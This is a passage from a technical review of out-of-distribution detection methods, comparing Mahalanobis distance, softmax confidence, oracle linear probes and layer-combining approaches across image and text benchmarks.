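Fine-tuning probably removed useful information, since the frozen encoder almost always recognized an image from another domain and the fine-tuned classifier often did not. Some of that information remained, because Mahalanobis distance made less than half as many errors on other domains as softmax confidence, using the same network. On colon slides, the FPR@95 was 53.0% for softmax confidence and 12.5% for Mahalanobis distance. Yang and colleagues say that they did not measure $I(x_d; z)$. Poor detection doesn't prove that the features contain little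 domain information, since the score may be using them badly, although good detection does prove that they contain a lot.

The frozen encoder has the opposite weakness. It accepted 79.7% of images from unseen classes in the same domain, because it had never learned which details distinguish one type of tissue from another. The last row of the table therefore uses both networks. The filter rejects an image if its distance to its 50th nearest training neighbour in DINOv2's feature space is larger than that of about 99% of the training images, and the classifier then accepts or rejects the rest using its own score. In the eleventh dataset, of rocks, outliers such as a marble countertop raised the filter's threshold so much that it still accepted 52.5% of images from other domains.

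### An oracle probe

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations inside a larger, frozen network, to estimate the best result that any feature-based score could reach. The researchers collected feature vectors from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, using both ImageNet images and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD (classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand), Textures (close-ups of patterns and surfaces) or iNaturalist (plants and animals). The researchers then trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate ImageNet images from OOD images and tested it on held-out images. A real detector isn't trained on the OOD data, so it should do worse.

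On the harder OOD sets even the oracle made errors, and the paper calls the gap between its AUROC and 100% irreducible. That is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear probe and bounds only linear scores. Suppose the ID features follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and the OOD features are spread evenly around a ring of radius 10 with the same centre. A linear probe gets an AUROC of 50%, since each direction has as many OOD points on one side as on the other, but distance from the centre separates the groups perfectly. In a layer with hundreds of features, a linear probe usually has enough directions to make the oracle a reasonable estimate of the limit, but it doesn't prove that a nonlinear score couldn't do better.

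Mahalanobis distance fell well short of the oracle. To find out why, the researchers compressed the features to their 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation, computed from ID and OOD images together, and kept whichever number gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average and closed nearly all of the reducible gap for the vision transformers. So the features held most of the needed information, but computing the distance over all of them diluted it.

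Features that don't shift can dilute the signal from one that does. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each following a standard normal distribution on ID inputs, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 3 standard deviations in one feature. A probe that has learned which feature shifts gets an AUROC of 98%. Distance from the centre gets 97% using that feature alone, 76% with 31 others added, and 58% with all 512.

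Choosing good features in advance does not avoid this problem. In one vision transformer's feature space, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. Balachandran (2026) gives the general reason in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. If OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by a shift in the average features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on the length of that shift relative to the spread of the ID data, not on its direction. A detector fitted to ID data alone cannot learn the direction. In the example with 512 features, it would get the same 58% whichever feature had shifted.

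In one of Balachandran's CIFAR experiments, the classifier's features held information that distance scores largely missed. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance reached 63.5%.

The NYU researchers trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified about 95% of test images correctly. With dogs as the OOD class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. They attribute this to the dogs' features overlapping almost entirely with the cats', because the network never needed to tell the two animals apart. This is probably right, but their plot shows the overlap in only two directions, and they report no oracle probe for this network. Dilution could also produce such a low AUROC, so the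 experiment does not prove that the features lack the information.

### Some failures come from the test

Balachandran also found that a test can mistakenly treat a class the classifier has learned as unfamiliar. One test of a scanned-document classifier treated memos as unfamiliar, and the detector's AUROC on them was 32.6%, far below chance. The classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector had used them to define what was familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the same detection score reached an AUROC of 91.1%.

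This mistake does not explain the poor results on standard benchmarks. Balachandran checked 24 common pairs of ID and OOD image sets for the pattern this mistake produces, near-perfect separation by a probe together with very poor detection by distance. The pattern appeared only in the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair described above, where nothing had leaked and the task was hard.

On 19 settings without the leak, a probe reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and its lead over the best ordinary detector ranged from almost nothing to 29 points. The gap was 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, 2 to 10 points for most near-OOD sets, and largest for a newsgroup classifier that had to recognize posts about Mac hardware as a new topic. These gaps are rougher than the CIFAR figures, because the probe read 77 numbers describing how the network reacted when some of its parts were switched off, while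 the strongest ordinary detectors read the features themselves. An earlier version of the paper reported that the gap grows as OOD inputs come closer to the training data. Balachandran withdrew the claim because the measure of closeness was a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

### Ambiguity in the logits

Missing features also affect a logit-based score, because the logits are computed from the features. The score also confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity, as Dirty-MNIST showed with artificial digits and the NYU researchers show with ordinary photographs. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, and human annotators had given some of them more than one valid label. These multi-label images got much higher uncertainty than other ImageNet images. Logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 60%.

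The reverse error was just as common. On striped patterns from Textures, all the logit-based scores performed near chance because the networks were as confident about stripes as about familiar objects. Across 14 image models and the three OOD sets, softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the largest logit, entropy and energy all averaged over 60%. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it classified real trucks.

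They found similar numbers for text with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The FPR@95 was 95% to 96% on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and 83% to 88% on QNLI, whose sentences come from questions about Wikipedia. The SNLI result is weak evidence of a fault because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. The model could answer many of these examples correctly, so accepting them may be right.

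Combining the two kinds of score does not reliably fix the problem. Adding a normalized Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence helped several models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty uses a two-step rule instead of a sum, so it would not mistake a picture of two objects for an OOD image just because its entropy is high. It would still accept any OOD image whose feature density is typical of in-distribution images.

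### Larger networks and broader training

Training on more varied data gives a network more reason to keep varied features. Consistent with this, Pearce and colleagues got nearly perfect out-of-distribution detection from networks pretrained on ImageNet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examines how far the benefit of pretraining extends. Across 54 image models, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose roughly linearly with ImageNet accuracy, up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, the results varied more and depended on the pretraining data.

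The models that did best on ImageNet-OOD had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 21,000 classes, before fine-tuning on the usual thousand. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from that same collection, so these models had already been trained on its supposedly unfamiliar classes, with labels. Their AUROC rose sharply while their accuracy hardly changed. This helps people who use the models, which have learned to recognize more kinds of object, but the overlap contaminates the benchmark as a test of detecting classes absent from training.

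The largest model in the study was ViT-G/14, a version of DINOv2. Even with this model, the oracle probe had more than 5% error when separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse. The errors that the paper attributes to missing information shrank only slowly as models grew. Softmax confidence improved but stayed poor, with its FPR@95 on Textures falling from 71.0% for a ResNet-18 to 48.0% for ViT-G/14.

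The argument is weakest for inputs that look very different from the training data. Hybrid scores worked well on Textures for many models, and in Balachandran's 18 far-OOD pairs the better of two distance scores always had an AUROC of at least 75%, often close to 100%. A network trained on digits can give a shoe unusual features without having learned what a shoe is, as long as it responds to some property that differs between shoes and digits. Images that differ from the training data in many ways are likely to differ in at least one property that the network's features retain.

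### Information in earlier layers

A feature missing from a network's last layer may still be present in earlier layers, and several recent papers use this. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) uses an entropy criterion that needs no OOD data to choose which layers of a pretrained model to combine. It reports gains over the best existing training-free methods of up to 10% on far-OOD benchmarks and more than 7% on near-OOD ones. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) also combines several layers without further training, and reports AUROC gains of up to 4.41%.

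The most useful layer depends on the kind of OOD input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that images from Textures and artificially corrupted images separate better from in-distribution images in earlier layers, while new kinds of object, from the hand-checked NINCO collection, separate best in the final layer. This makes sense because early layers respond to edges and surfaces, which later layers combine into representations of objects. Choosing a layer therefore poses the same problem as choosing features, since the best choice depends on inputs the detector has not seen.

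*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses changes in an image's representation from layer to layer. Adding this information to nearest-neighbour distance in the final layer lowered FPR@95 by 8.75 points on average over 152 comparisons, and improved the result in 127 of them.
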